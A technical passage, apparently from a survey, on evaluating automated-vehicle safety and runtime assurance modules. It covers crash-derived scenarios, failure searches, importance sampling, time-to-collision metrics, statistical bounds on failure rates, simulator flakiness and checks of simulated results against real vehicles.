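*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures the volume of the dangerous region, which is how much of the parameter space it takes up, and distinguishes this from a crash rate, which weights each part of the region by how often it occurs in traffic. In the grid above, the untrusted controller fails from 11 of the 14 recoverable starts, or 79%. If 99% of real approaches began in the three safe cells, it would fail in 1% of approaches. The volume is much easier to compute because it needs no traffic data.

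If a tester draws starting conditions from recorded traffic but then changes how that traffic behaves, the simulation won't give a real-world crash rate. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) takes its starting conditions from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and runs each method 1,000 times. But it deliberately makes the other traffic riskier after the start, so its collision rates don't apply to ordinary motorway driving.

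### Starts from real crashes

Crash records supply dangerous situations that actually happened. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) uses 143 filmed crashes between two passenger cars in China. Zhou estimated the speeds from the video frames, reconstructed the moments before impact, and concentrated on rear-end crashes, the most common type. Four parameters describe each situation: the test car's speed (9 to 16.5 m/s), the speed of the car ahead (5.5 to 15.5 m/s), the distance between them (13.5 to 32.5 m) and the leading car's braking (0.05 to 1.85 m/s²). Dividing these ranges into small steps gave 60,480 concrete situations.

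The method is reasonable, but it removes much of what made the crashes unusual. Zhou discarded values beyond the upper and lower quartiles as outliers, which excludes the hardest braking in the records. The surroundings combine six common features of the crashes: a straight road, a dry surface, clear weather, daylight, no signals and no obstructions. Each feature appears in more than half of the crashes, but if they were independent, only about 10% of the crashes would have all six.

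Every run then gets a severity band based on its smallest time to collision. Zhou used the bands to compare a search method with random draws from the same 60,480 situations. The system under test was Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software.

| Smallest time to collision | Band | Share of search runs | Share of random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Crash | 23.02% | 4.37% |
| Up to 0.5 s | Near-crash | 14.46% | 2.97% |
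| 0.5 to 1 s | High risk | 12.08% | 2.49% |
| 1 to 2 s | Risk | 34.44% | 8.85% |
| Over 2 s | Risk-free | 16.00% | 81.33% |

The search hit crashes about five times as often as random draws. Neither percentage is Apollo's crash rate on the road, because even the random draws treat all 60,480 situations as equally common. The bands indicate severity only roughly. A car 0.4 m from the next one and closing at 1 m/s is in the near-crash band, while one 6 m away and closing at 10 m/s is only in the high-risk band, although its crash would be far worse.

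Simulations that begin from reconstructed starting conditions still need the other drivers to behave believably. Existing crash simulations are biased in how road users behave and in which situations occur, according to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026). Its method, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated traffic through four stages: forming an intention, becoming aware of the risk, responding to the emergency, and colliding.

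### Searching for the smallest margin

A search uses the result of each run to choose the next. In the car-following example, it could minimise the signed margin from temporal logic. From a starting gap of 12 m, that margin is lower at a closing speed of 4 m/s than at 3 m/s, so the search would try higher speeds next. Without restrictions, it would soon end up at starts just outside the unsafe set with very high closing speeds, where the margin is lowest and a crash is unavoidable. The tester therefore has to restrict the search to starts from which a crash can be avoided.

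Zhou's search randomly changes one of the four parameters and then tries a nearby situation it hasn't tested yet. If the time to collision falls, the search continues from the new situation. If it rises, the search may still continue from there, with a probability that shrinks over time. This technique, called simulated annealing, helps the search leave a cluster of similar crashes.

Searches that reward only closeness often get stuck in such a cluster. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) found that the tool AV-Fuzzer kept returning to the same near-collision pattern for this reason. Closeness can also predict crashes poorly, since cars often pass within a metre of each other without danger. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compared searches around the moments its forecasting method ranked as riskiest with searches around the moments when vehicles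 were closest. For InterFuser, a learned driving system, searches around the riskiest moments found 57 collisions from 174 moments, while searches around the closest moments found 19 from 181.

A search can look for faults other than collisions. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) also tested Apollo 7.0. They read its planning code to find out which changes of situation the planner recognises, such as going from lane-following to a stop sign. Combining 30 of these with different movements of one other car gave 712 starting situations. Their program varied these into 20,635 tests, keeping the variants with the highest hazard scores. The other car always started at a safe distance and speed, so an unfair start was unlikely to cause the failures.

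Kim and colleagues found 520 hazardous behaviours and traced them to 15 causes. They patched four of the causes, and those problems disappeared. The number of causes is more informative here than the number of failures, since a search can easily produce many variants of one bug. At least 407 of the failures involved no collision; the car instead got stuck or failed to complete its task. In one case, the car started in the rightmost of four lanes and needed to reach the leftmost. The planner allows a lane change only if the lane centres are at most 3.8 m apart, but on this road they were 3.88 m apart, so it never planned the change. A search that only minimised the distance to other cars would not have been guided towards this start.

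Adaptive stress testing also considers how likely each failure is. A reinforcement learning agent controls the disturbances, such as small changes in the leader's speed, and receives more reward for a failure that needs only likely disturbances. Suppose each disturbance follows a bell curve and a crash requires four of them to add up to four standard deviations. Four disturbances of one standard deviation each are about 400 times as likely as one of four standard deviations and three of zero, so the search should prefer the first combination. The search gives engineers a plausible failure to fix first, but not the total probability of all failures. Zhou cautions that reinforcement learning can be unstable and slow to converge.

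### Starts written by language models

A language model can propose starting conditions from a written description. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) divides the space around the test car into eight regions, and a small model writes a sequence of regions and speeds for each of the other cars. When the collision rate stops rising, a stronger model uses the recent results to suggest a new direction for the search. In CARLA, 91% of the resulting scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for a genetic search and 64% for an earlier language-model method.

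Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, ran models on a laptop to arrange obstacles for a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order. They compared the model's layouts with two sets of random ones, with 512 layouts of each kind, each run 50 times. The robot failed more often in the model's layouts. However, the model usually chose the maximum number of tiles and obstacles, while the random layouts varied the numbers, so crowding alone may explain some of the difference.

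Hodge and colleagues' work also shows why the validity checks shouldn't rely on the model. When they removed the system description from the prompt, the model placed obstacles on the robot's starting position. Even with full instructions, it sometimes exceeded the limit of ten obstacles. They recommend using ordinary software to catch such errors.

Generated code can also fail to run. Saha and colleagues had GPT-4 write Scenic programs for eight traffic rules, with one attempt at each, and only three compiled. They used a 2023 version of the model, so this is weak evidence about current models.

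### Importance sampling

To estimate how often failures happen, a tester has to take account of how common each start is. Random draws do this automatically but waste most of the runs. Importance sampling draws dangerous starts more often than they occur and then gives each resulting failure a smaller weight to compensate:

weight = probability of the start in traffic / probability of the start in the test

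Suppose 1 approach in 1,000 begins in a risky state, 10% of those end in a crash, and no others do. The true crash rate is then 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 random runs would produce one crash on average, and often none. If the tester instead draws risky starts half of the time, 10,000 runs include about 5,000 risky ones and 500 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

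500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0001

This is the correct rate, with a typical error of about 4%. Plain random sampling would need over five million runs to be as precise.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a test of this kind for outside assessors in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They build simulated traffic that matches recorded driving, make dangerous behaviour by the other vehicles more frequent, and use weights to correct for the increase. They pair this with a second test, a set of predefined situations similar to a human driving test. The second test checks basic skills but doesn't give a crash rate.

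The estimate is unbiased only for the simulated traffic, so any error in how that traffic behaves carries over into the estimate. It also becomes unstable if crashes happen from starts where the tester didn't expect them. In the example, an ordinary start has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so a single crash from an ordinary start would triple the estimate. This is a realistic worry, since Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A tester should therefore include plenty of ordinary starts and report any crash with a large weight separately.

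### Unavoidable crashes

A method that aims for collisions will find many that no controller could have prevented. Ghazal and colleagues count a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the test car had at least 5 m of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than

v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5

metres, where v is its speed in m/s. With CARLA's built-in autopilot driving, only 39.80% of the collisions met this standard under one rule for the test car's speed, and 80.27% did under another. The high collision rate therefore overstates how many weaknesses the method found, especially in the first setting.

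The formula is approximate, and Ghazal and colleagues call the result weak evidence. The formula assumes that the car has to stop completely, which takes 45.8 m at 24 m/s. If the car is 12 m behind a leader doing 20 m/s, the formula would therefore class a collision as unavoidable, although the safe controller in the car-following example can prevent it. The formula can also make the opposite error, because it classes a car with a clear road ahead as able to avoid a collision even if another vehicle hits it from behind.

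*ReactBench-AD* (2026) uses a more direct check. It inserts an object into the path of a recorded drive and calculates whether braking at any constant rate up to 8 m/s² would have prevented the collision. When the object was half a second ahead, 22% of the cases in one dataset and 28% in another were unavoidable. Excluding them changed the main result by at most 0.2 percentage points. Unavoidable cases therefore don't always distort a comparison, but testers have to identify them to know whether they do.

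Zhou's ranges probably also include some unavoidable crashes. In the hardest case, the test car travels at 16.5 m/s, 13.5 m behind a car that is travelling at 5.5 m/s and braking at 1.85 m/s². Kim and colleagues give Apollo's maximum braking as 6 m/s². Even if the test car braked that hard from the first instant, it would need a gap of 14.6 m to avoid hitting the car ahead.

A crash that is unavoidable from a test's starting conditions may have been avoidable earlier. Liu and colleagues point out that a good driver doesn't linger in another car's blind spot, which makes a dangerous cut-in less likely. A test that begins as the other car cuts in can't show whether the test car avoids blind spots, so the tester should start the test several seconds earlier and let the test car control its own position.

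### What coverage percentages measure

Coverage is the share of something that the tests have reached, and papers differ widely in what they count. Kim and colleagues' tests ran 83.63% of the functions in Apollo's planning code and reached 63.22% of the possible outcomes at its decision points. The rest is untested, and the code that did run may still contain bugs that appear only at other speeds or distances.

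Saha and colleagues count the different ways the conditions of a traffic rule can arise. With 80 simulations, their method reached 12 of 15 feasible combinations, while the next best method reached 5. No method covered the case where the test car overtakes using the oncoming lane, because the driving systems they tested would not overtake that way, so arranging the start and the route doesn't guarantee that the car will enter the situation of interest.

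Zhou reports that the search covered 96.83% of the crash situations found by at least one of the four methods compared. This total excludes any crash situations in the grid that all four missed.

The random draws led to a crash 4.37% of the time, which suggests that about 2,640 of the 60,480 situations end in a crash. The search found about 2,530 of these in 11,000 tests, so it probably did find nearly all of them. The published percentages also imply that the rival methods each ran about 15,000 tests instead of the stated 11,000, which would make the search's advantage larger than it looks.

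Other testers can do the same by running a modest random sample alongside any search. The share of randomly found failures that the search also found estimates the search's coverage, at least within the ranges and unsafe sets the tester chose.

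## Measuring performance and counting failures

A single run produces hundreds of recorded states, which the tester has to reduce to a few numbers. Miller and colleagues built five measures into RTAEval: distance from the unsafe set, time to collision, the share of time each controller drives, the number of switches and the decision module's computing time. The tester has to work out failure rates and needless takeovers separately, from many runs or from reruns.

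| Measure | What it records | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Share of runs that enter the unsafe set | How bad each failure was |
| Smallest distance | Closest approach to the unsafe set | How little time was left to act |
| Smallest time to collision | Least time until contact at constant speeds | Whether braking could still help |
| Untrusted share | Share of time the untrusted controller drives | Whether the vehicle did its job |
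| Number of switches | How often control changes hands | How long each takeover lasted |
| Needless takeovers | Takeovers the run would have been safe without | What the module could have known |
| Computing time | Time per decision | The slowest decisions, if only the average appears |

A failure rate counts every entry into the unsafe set equally. In the car-following run that starts with a gap of 12 m and a speed of 24 m/s, the untrusted controller alone enters the unsafe set at a closing speed of 0.8 m/s and comes no closer than 4.8 m to the leader. A car that hits the leader at 10 m/s would also count as one failure. The tester should therefore record the closing speed on entry as well as the failure rate, and state whether the rate is per run, per hour or per takeover. The SOTER drone's crashes showed how much the choice of unit can matter.

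The smallest distance does not always show how close a car came to failing. In the same run, a handover at 0.4 s gives a smallest gap of 5.96 m, but a handover one step later fails. A car that slowly approached to 5.96 m at 0.5 m/s would get the same score with almost 2 s to spare.

### Time to collision

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. It can also be measured to the edge of the unsafe set, which the car reaches 5 m before a collision in the car-following example. *HERMES* (2026), which presents a method for predicting traffic conflicts, traces the measure to a 1972 paper by Hayward and notes that its assumption of constant speed and direction often fails at urban junctions. Time to collision can also rank states wrongly on a straight road.

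| Gap and closing speed | Time to unsafe set | Time to contact | Braking needed | Can full braking save it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 m, 14 m/s | 1.7 s | 2.1 s | 4.1 m/s² | No |
| 9 m, 4 m/s | 1.0 s | 2.3 s | 2.0 m/s² | Yes |
| 9 m, 5 m/s | 0.8 s | 1.8 s | 3.1 m/s² | Yes |

The car with 1.7 s left can no longer avoid a collision, because it would need a gap of more than 29.5 m to do so, while the cars with 1.0 s and 0.8 s can still brake in time. Ranking by time to collision puts the first two rows in the right order but not the first and third. The error arises because braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed, and time to collision does not account for braking.

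The braking needed, often called the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, ranks all three correctly. In this example it is w²/(2(g − 5)), where g is the gap and w is the closing speed. If it is above 4 m/s², the brakes can't prevent a failure. On a real road, the tester also has to know how hard the car can brake.

There is also no agreed threshold for danger. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), many events with a time to collision under 1.5 s end safely, and measures like this are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk. The table suggests that even the ranking is reliable only between states with similar closing speeds.

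Both measures fail when the gap isn't shrinking. Time to collision is then infinite and the braking needed is zero, even if the following car is accelerating hard. Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, found that the gap wasn't shrinking in 51% of 745,540 recorded moments of car-following on a Chinese expressway. Laughter proposes a score based on how far the gap would shrink if the lead car braked now and the following car kept its present acceleration for a reaction time before braking too.

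Suppose the test car is 30 m behind the leader and both are doing 20 m/s. Because their speeds are equal, the time to collision, which ignores acceleration, is infinite. The leader then brakes at 6 m/s², and the test car brakes equally hard after a reaction time of 1 s. If the test car holds its speed during that second, the gap shrinks to 10 m. If it accelerates at 4 m/s² instead, it hits the leader.

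The new score was above zero in 98.8% of the moments when the follower wasn't faster, but this is unimpressive because almost any follower gets closer to a leader that brakes first. A more useful figure is that 7.6% of those moments would have led to a collision if the leader had braked. Both figures depend on the assumed braking and reaction time, and the score is relevant only if the leader might brake, which it never does in the car-following example.

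### How much the untrusted controller drives

The earlier run from 12 m and 24 m/s was extended to 15 s, with the decision module using the recoverable set to decide when to switch controllers. The untrusted controller drives for 96.7% of the time, and the safe controller takes over three times, for a total of half a second. If the untrusted controller is replaced by a hostile one that always accelerates, the hostile controller drives for 3.3% of the time. The module, the car and the starting state are the same in both runs, so the untrusted controller's share of driving time means little unless the tester also names that controller.

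The number of switches can also be misleading. The first run has six switches and the second has only three, even though the safe controller does nearly all the driving in the second.

A tester can find needless takeovers by restarting the simulation from the moment of each takeover and leaving the untrusted controller in charge. If the run stays safe, the takeover was needless. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) tunes its switching rule for few safety violations and a high proportion of necessary takeovers.

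Whether a takeover looks needless depends on what counts as one takeover. Suppose a cautious module brakes for two steps in the same run, at 0.2 s and 0.3 s. Removing only the first step leaves a smallest gap of 6.04 m, and removing only the second leaves 6.12 m, so each looks needless by itself. Removing both leaves 4.80 m, which is a failure. The tester should therefore remove all the steps of a takeover at once.

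A takeover can also seem needless only in hindsight. If an oncoming car might have turned across the test car's path but didn't, the takeover was still justified. Rerunning the moment with several plausible movements of the other car gives a fairer count of needless takeovers.

### Decisions that come late

RTAEval's simulator waits for each decision, however long it takes. The table shows the average time per decision, which Miller and colleagues measured with a simulation step of 50 ms. SimRTA simulates the untrusted controller forward in time, and ReachRTA computes reachable sets.

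| Scenario | Vehicles | SimRTA (ms) | ReachRTA (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following | 1 | 0.07 | 1.71 |
| Car-following | 5 | 0.16 | 5.96 |
| Aircraft in two dimensions | 1 | 4.99 | 37.10 |
| Aircraft in two dimensions | 3 | 11.84 | 58.83 |
| Aircraft in two dimensions | 10 | 49.77 | 114.08 |
| Ground collision | 1 | 6.08 | 47.65 |
| Ground collision | 3 | 17.84 | 71.11 |

The paper lists one aircraft in the last row, but the total running time is consistent with three. The totals also show that each figure is the time taken to decide for a single aircraft. If one computer had to decide for all ten aircraft in turn, ReachRTA would need about 1.1 s for every 50 ms of flight.

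In three of the seven cases, ReachRTA takes longer than the time step to make a decision on average. In the ground-collision scenario with a single aircraft, its average is only 2 ms under this limit, so some decisions probably take too long. RTAEval also records the maximum time, which is more useful for safety than the average.

While a vehicle waits for a decision, it keeps following its last command. In the run that starts at 12 m and 24 m/s, a handover decision that arrives 0.1 s late causes a failure, even though the module's logic is correct. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe real-time reachability as analysis that fits within the vehicle's computing budget.

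A tester can reproduce computing delays in simulation by measuring how long each decision takes to compute, ideally on the vehicle's own computer, and applying the command only after that delay. The report should state how many decisions missed their deadline and what the vehicle did in the meantime.

### Reading the 2023 comparison

In 2023, Miller and colleagues compared SimRTA, ReachRTA and their learned module in five scenarios. In the first four, they ran each method from three starts, only one of which they had used to train the learned module. The fifth, a fleet scenario with four followers, has one start and no results for SimRTA. Each cell below gives the untrusted share and the lowest time to collision with the unsafe set across the starts.

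| Scenario | SimRTA | ReachRTA | Learned module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following | 66–70%, −0.58 s | 12–19%, −19 s | 54–72%, 0.62 s |
| Following a circling leader | 65–69%, 0.11 s | 20–36%, 0.15 s | 48–53%, 0.09 s |
| The same with an obstacle | 51–52%, 0.03 s | 76–78%, 0.03 s | 49–54%, 0.18 s |
| Aircraft among buildings | 66%, 0.37 s | 65–66%, 0.48 s | 86–89%, 0.64 s |
| Fleet | – | 54%, 0.001 s | 47%, 0.21 s |

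No method gave the untrusted controller the highest share of the driving in every scenario. In car-following, the learned module let it drive three to five times as much as ReachRTA did, but with an obstacle its share was about 77% under ReachRTA and 52% under the learned module. Miller and colleagues conclude that training had produced a safe module for the obstacle scenario but not the best one. SimRTA's high share in car-following should not count in its favor, because it broke the safety rule from two of the three starts.

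The fleet result shows why computing time should be reported with the safety figures. ReachRTA came within about a thousandth of a second of the unsafe set, and its decisions took 876 ms on average, compared with about 6 ms for the learned module. On a real aircraft, the ReachRTA run would very likely have failed.

A negative time to collision means that the vehicle has entered the unsafe set, but its magnitude is a poor measure of severity. A car 0.95 m inside the set and closing at 0.05 m/s scores −19 s. A car equally far inside but closing at 9.5 m/s is in far more danger, yet it scores only −0.1 s.

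ReachRTA's negative value in car-following is surprising. Miller and colleagues attribute such violations to checking predictions against the unsafe set, which can cause a late handover. But they also write that they used the recoverable set in car-following, a choice they prove is safe.

There are at least three possible explanations:

- The start may have been outside the recoverable set, a case the proof excludes.
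- The formula may have assumed continuous motion and been slightly too generous for a simulation that moves in steps.
- The measure may have misfired, since dividing the distance by the closing speed also gives a negative number when a car is safely outside the set and dropping back.

The paper doesn't settle the question. The learned module stayed safe from the same start, which is compatible with the first explanation. In this scenario, the safe controller brakes in proportion to its errors, sometimes too gently, while the untrusted one brakes fully when it gets close. A module that used the untrusted controller's braking could therefore stay safe where the safe controller alone would fail. Checking whether the first state is in the recoverable set would test this explanation.

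The comparison also shows that the share of time spent using the untrusted controller is a poor measure of how well the vehicle does its job. Miller and colleagues trained a second version of the learned module, rewarding it for keeping the follower in a zone behind the leader. In car-following, this version used the untrusted controller 5.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the first. It still kept the follower about 6% closer to the leader on average, which is slightly better if the purpose is to follow closely.

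More recent comparisons add other measures. The gatekeeper comparison by Kim and colleagues reports whether the vehicle reached its goal and also how far ahead each method had approved the untrusted controller. On the highway this averaged 6.00 s for gatekeeper and 0.03 s for model predictive shielding. These averages mostly reflect the settings, since gatekeeper searched at most 6 s ahead and shielding never approves more than one 0.05 s update.

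### How many runs without a failure are enough

In a further trial, Miller and colleagues varied the parameters randomly and ran ReachRTA and the learned module 100 times in each scenario. Neither failed once. This doesn't establish a failure rate of zero. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

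p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

For 100 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.95%, so a module that fails on average once in 40 runs could still have passed. The 95% confidence means that a module with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of completing all the runs without a failure.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
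| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

At the speeds in RTAEval's timing tests, 30,000 runs on a single computer would take about nine minutes for one car with SimRTA and about 160 days for ten aircraft with ReachRTA.

The 100 runs without a failure also help explain ReachRTA's earlier failure. If its failure rate in car-following is no more than 3%, the chance of at least one failure in three random starts is at most 9%. The three earlier starts were therefore probably harder than the random ones, or the negative value was an error in the measure.

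A test that allows some failures needs more runs than one that allows none. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating learned controllers, calculates how many runs it takes to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%.

| Failures seen | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 2 | 105 |
| 3 | 132 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose someone plans 45 runs, sees one failure and extends the test to 77. A controller that fails exactly 5% of the time would have a 14.5% chance of passing this two-stage test, which is over the 10% limit at the stated confidence level. If the tester repairs the controller after a failure, the count also restarts, because the earlier runs tested different software.

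Choosing the best of several versions causes a similar problem. A version that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 runs. If a developer tests 20 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 62%. The chosen version therefore needs a fresh set of runs.

Some assessors start from a stated prior belief about the software and update it as results arrive. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares several cautious versions of this approach for a driving monitor. All of them require the same number of correct classifications if there are no failures, but they give different results after a single failure. In most versions, enough further successes can restore confidence, but in one version confidence drops to zero.

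When failures are common, an interval around the observed rate is more informative than an upper bound. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example with 45 near misses in 2,000 simulated runs. The rate is 2.25%, and the usual bell-curve formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 2.9%. That formula is unreliable when failures are rare, and with no failures it gives an interval of zero width.

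### What the bound assumes

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent random draws from the conditions the claim covers. A hundred points on a grid don't meet this assumption, and neither do runs from a search for failures, which is designed to favour dangerous starts. If the simulator is deterministic, running ten starts ten times each counts as only ten runs, and the bound is 26% instead of 3%.

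The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions sampled. Pooling the learned module's clean runs from all five scenarios would give 500 runs and a bound of 0.6%, but that bound would apply only to a vehicle that encounters the five scenarios equally often.

ISO 21448, a standard on hazards caused by the limits of a driving function, applies the same arithmetic to distance or time driven. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the required exposure without a hazardous event is −ln(α) divided by the acceptable event rate, where α is 1 minus the confidence level. For 95% confidence and one event per million hours, this is about 3 million hours. The paper adds that the test must sufficiently cover the relevant hazardous situations, known and unknown, which is much harder to demonstrate than the number of hours.

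### Runs that don't repeat

The simple car-following simulation gives the same result every time, but many larger simulators don't. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) reports running 220 traffic situations ten times each in CARLA with a learned driving system. Results differed between identical runs in 96 situations, or 43.6%. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, results varied between runs in only 3 of 1,000 situations. The two tests used different driving software and different situations, so the simulator may not explain the whole difference.

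Osikowicz and colleagues compared the number of violations of each rule, so the 43.6% includes situations with one collision in some runs and two in others, not just tests that switched between pass and fail. But collisions with other vehicles, usually the main concern of a safety test, were among the least repeatable results. In one situation, a car cut in ahead of the test car in some runs, causing a severe collision that stopped the test car. In other runs, the car cut in from behind, and the test car could finish the route after the collision.

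In nearly every CARLA situation, the runs diverged within the first three observations, so the most likely cause is how the simulator sets up a run. The software under test can also cause divergence. In Sagmeister and colleagues' race-car simulation, one cause was a solver in the motion controller that didn't always return the same answer. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists rounding in calculations, the order of events, message delays and variation in a neural network's computing time as causes.

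Some of this variation is worth keeping, since a real car's messages also arrive at slightly different times, and a system that fails because of these differences has a real fault. But deliberate randomness should come from a recorded seed, a number that lets the tester reproduce the random choices. Accidental variation from the simulator is harder to justify, because nobody has checked that it resembles variation on the road.

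Repeating a run from the same start shows how reliable the result is. If a start leads to failure 30% of the time, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs have a 3% chance. Ten runs are much less useful for a start that fails 5% of the time, because they have a 60% chance of missing the problem.

For estimating the overall failure rate with a fixed number of runs, new starts are better than repeated ones. A thousand random starts run once each give an estimate at least as precise as a hundred starts run ten times each, and usually a more precise one. Repeats are more useful for diagnosing a failure or for comparing two modules from the same start, where a difference in a single pair of runs may be luck. They also matter in a search for failures, because a chance result can send the search in the wrong direction. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing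 Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) studied this effect on randomised test methods.

A tester should never rerun a failed test until it passes and then report the pass. A starting state that fails half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The failure counts even if nobody can reproduce it, and a saved trace of the original run may be the only evidence of what happened.

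A perfectly repeatable result can still be wrong. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows the same lane-keeping system driving the same road in three simulators. The car completed the road in all three, but its driving counted as a failure in two. Rerunning the test in only one simulator would not have revealed the disagreement.

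## Checking simulated results against the road

Simulators can agree with each other and still all be wrong about a real car, so the tester has to repeat some of the simulated runs with the vehicle itself. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which simulated results can mislead. If simulated conditions are easier than real ones, the tests miss failures that the real vehicle would have, which creates false confidence. Faults in the simulator cause false alarms, and engineers then spend time on problems that the vehicle doesn't have.

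The tester should repeat some simulated runs that failed, some that passed narrowly and some that passed easily. Repeating only the failed runs would reveal the false alarms but none of the missed failures. On a track, a soft dummy can stand in for the leading car or a pedestrian.

A test driver will never start at exactly 24 m/s and 12 m behind the leader. In the car-following example, a 1 m/s difference in starting speed reversed the untrusted controller's result, so a mismatch at the start can look like a simulator error. After each track run, the tester should rerun the simulation from the speed and gap that the instruments recorded, and compare the paths, the smallest margins and the verdicts. Comparing only the verdicts reveals little when most runs pass. If the simulated and real cars each pass 95% of runs for unrelated reasons, their verdicts will still match about 90% of the time.

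### An early test with a full-size car

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to search for dangerous variants of a situation with a pedestrian, then repeated selected variants with a real autonomous car on a test track. On the track, the car behaved unsafely in 62.5% of the variants that had failed in simulation and safely in 93.3% of those that had passed.

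This is good evidence that simulation can find situations worth testing on a track, since more than half of the simulated failures also happened there, but much weaker evidence that a car is safe if it passes in simulation. The smallest counts that would give these percentages are 5 of 8 failures and 14 of 15 passes. If the count was 14 of 15, the 95% interval for the share of simulated passes that would fail on the track runs from under 1% to about 32%. The percentages also depend on which variants the researchers chose to repeat, so they don't apply to simulated runs in general.

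### One small car, tested four ways

A more recent experiment shows where such disagreements come from. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) built a simulated copy of a small indoor robot car and its tracks. They tested two driving systems, a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands and a system that found obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them.

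Each system drove in pure simulation, in reality, and in two hybrids of them. In the vehicle-in-the-loop hybrid, the real car moved around the room but its driving system received simulated sensor data. In the mixed-reality hybrid, the system received real sensor data with simulated objects drawn in. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| System and track | Reality | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
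|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

In 29 runs, the simulation produced 5 failures (17%) and the real tests produced 7 (24%). All 5 simulated failures were false alarms, and the simulation missed all 7 real ones. A tester who compared only the overall failure rates might have been fairly satisfied with the simulation.

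The camera system's row is stronger evidence than the depth-sensor system's. If each system were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, a split as uneven as the depth-sensor system's 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would still occur about 8% of the time. A split as uneven as the camera system's 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur less than 1% of the time. The experiment used one small, slow car indoors with stationary obstacles, so the rates can't be applied to road vehicles.

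Comparing simulated and real paths reveals errors that pass/fail results miss. Lambertenghi and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that could join two walkers if each followed one of the paths without turning back. For the camera system on the hard layout, the simulated path was 3.25 m from the real one, on a track only about 4 m across. With mixed reality, the distance was 0.30 m. On the easy layout, every run passed, but the simulated path was still 0.53 m from the real one, so the simulator was wrong there too, though not by enough to change the result.

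### Finding which model is wrong

A difference between a simulated run and a real one could come from the model of the vehicle, the sensors or the other road users. To find out which, the tester can replace one part of the simulation at a time with a recording from the real run.

To check the vehicle model, testers start the simulator from the measured state and replay the recorded steering, throttle and brake commands. No sensors or decisions are involved, so any difference in the motion comes from the vehicle model. When Lambertenghi and colleagues did this, the real car's turning radius averaged 1.79 m to the left and 1.14 m to the right, while the simulated car's was about 0.98 m both ways. They suspect that the model's calibration used only right turns. A simulated car that turns too tightly can avoid an obstacle that the real one would hit. The simulated braking distance was also about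 2 cm shorter than the real 18 cm, but the spread was 6 cm, so that difference may be noise.

To check the sensors, the tester can place the simulated car where the real one was and compare what the detection software reports from the real and simulated data. The tester can also bypass detection, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did on the hard layout by giving the planner of the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, where it had failed four of eight before, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 m, so the failures had come from detection. Steering errors mattered less because the controller kept correcting the car's path.

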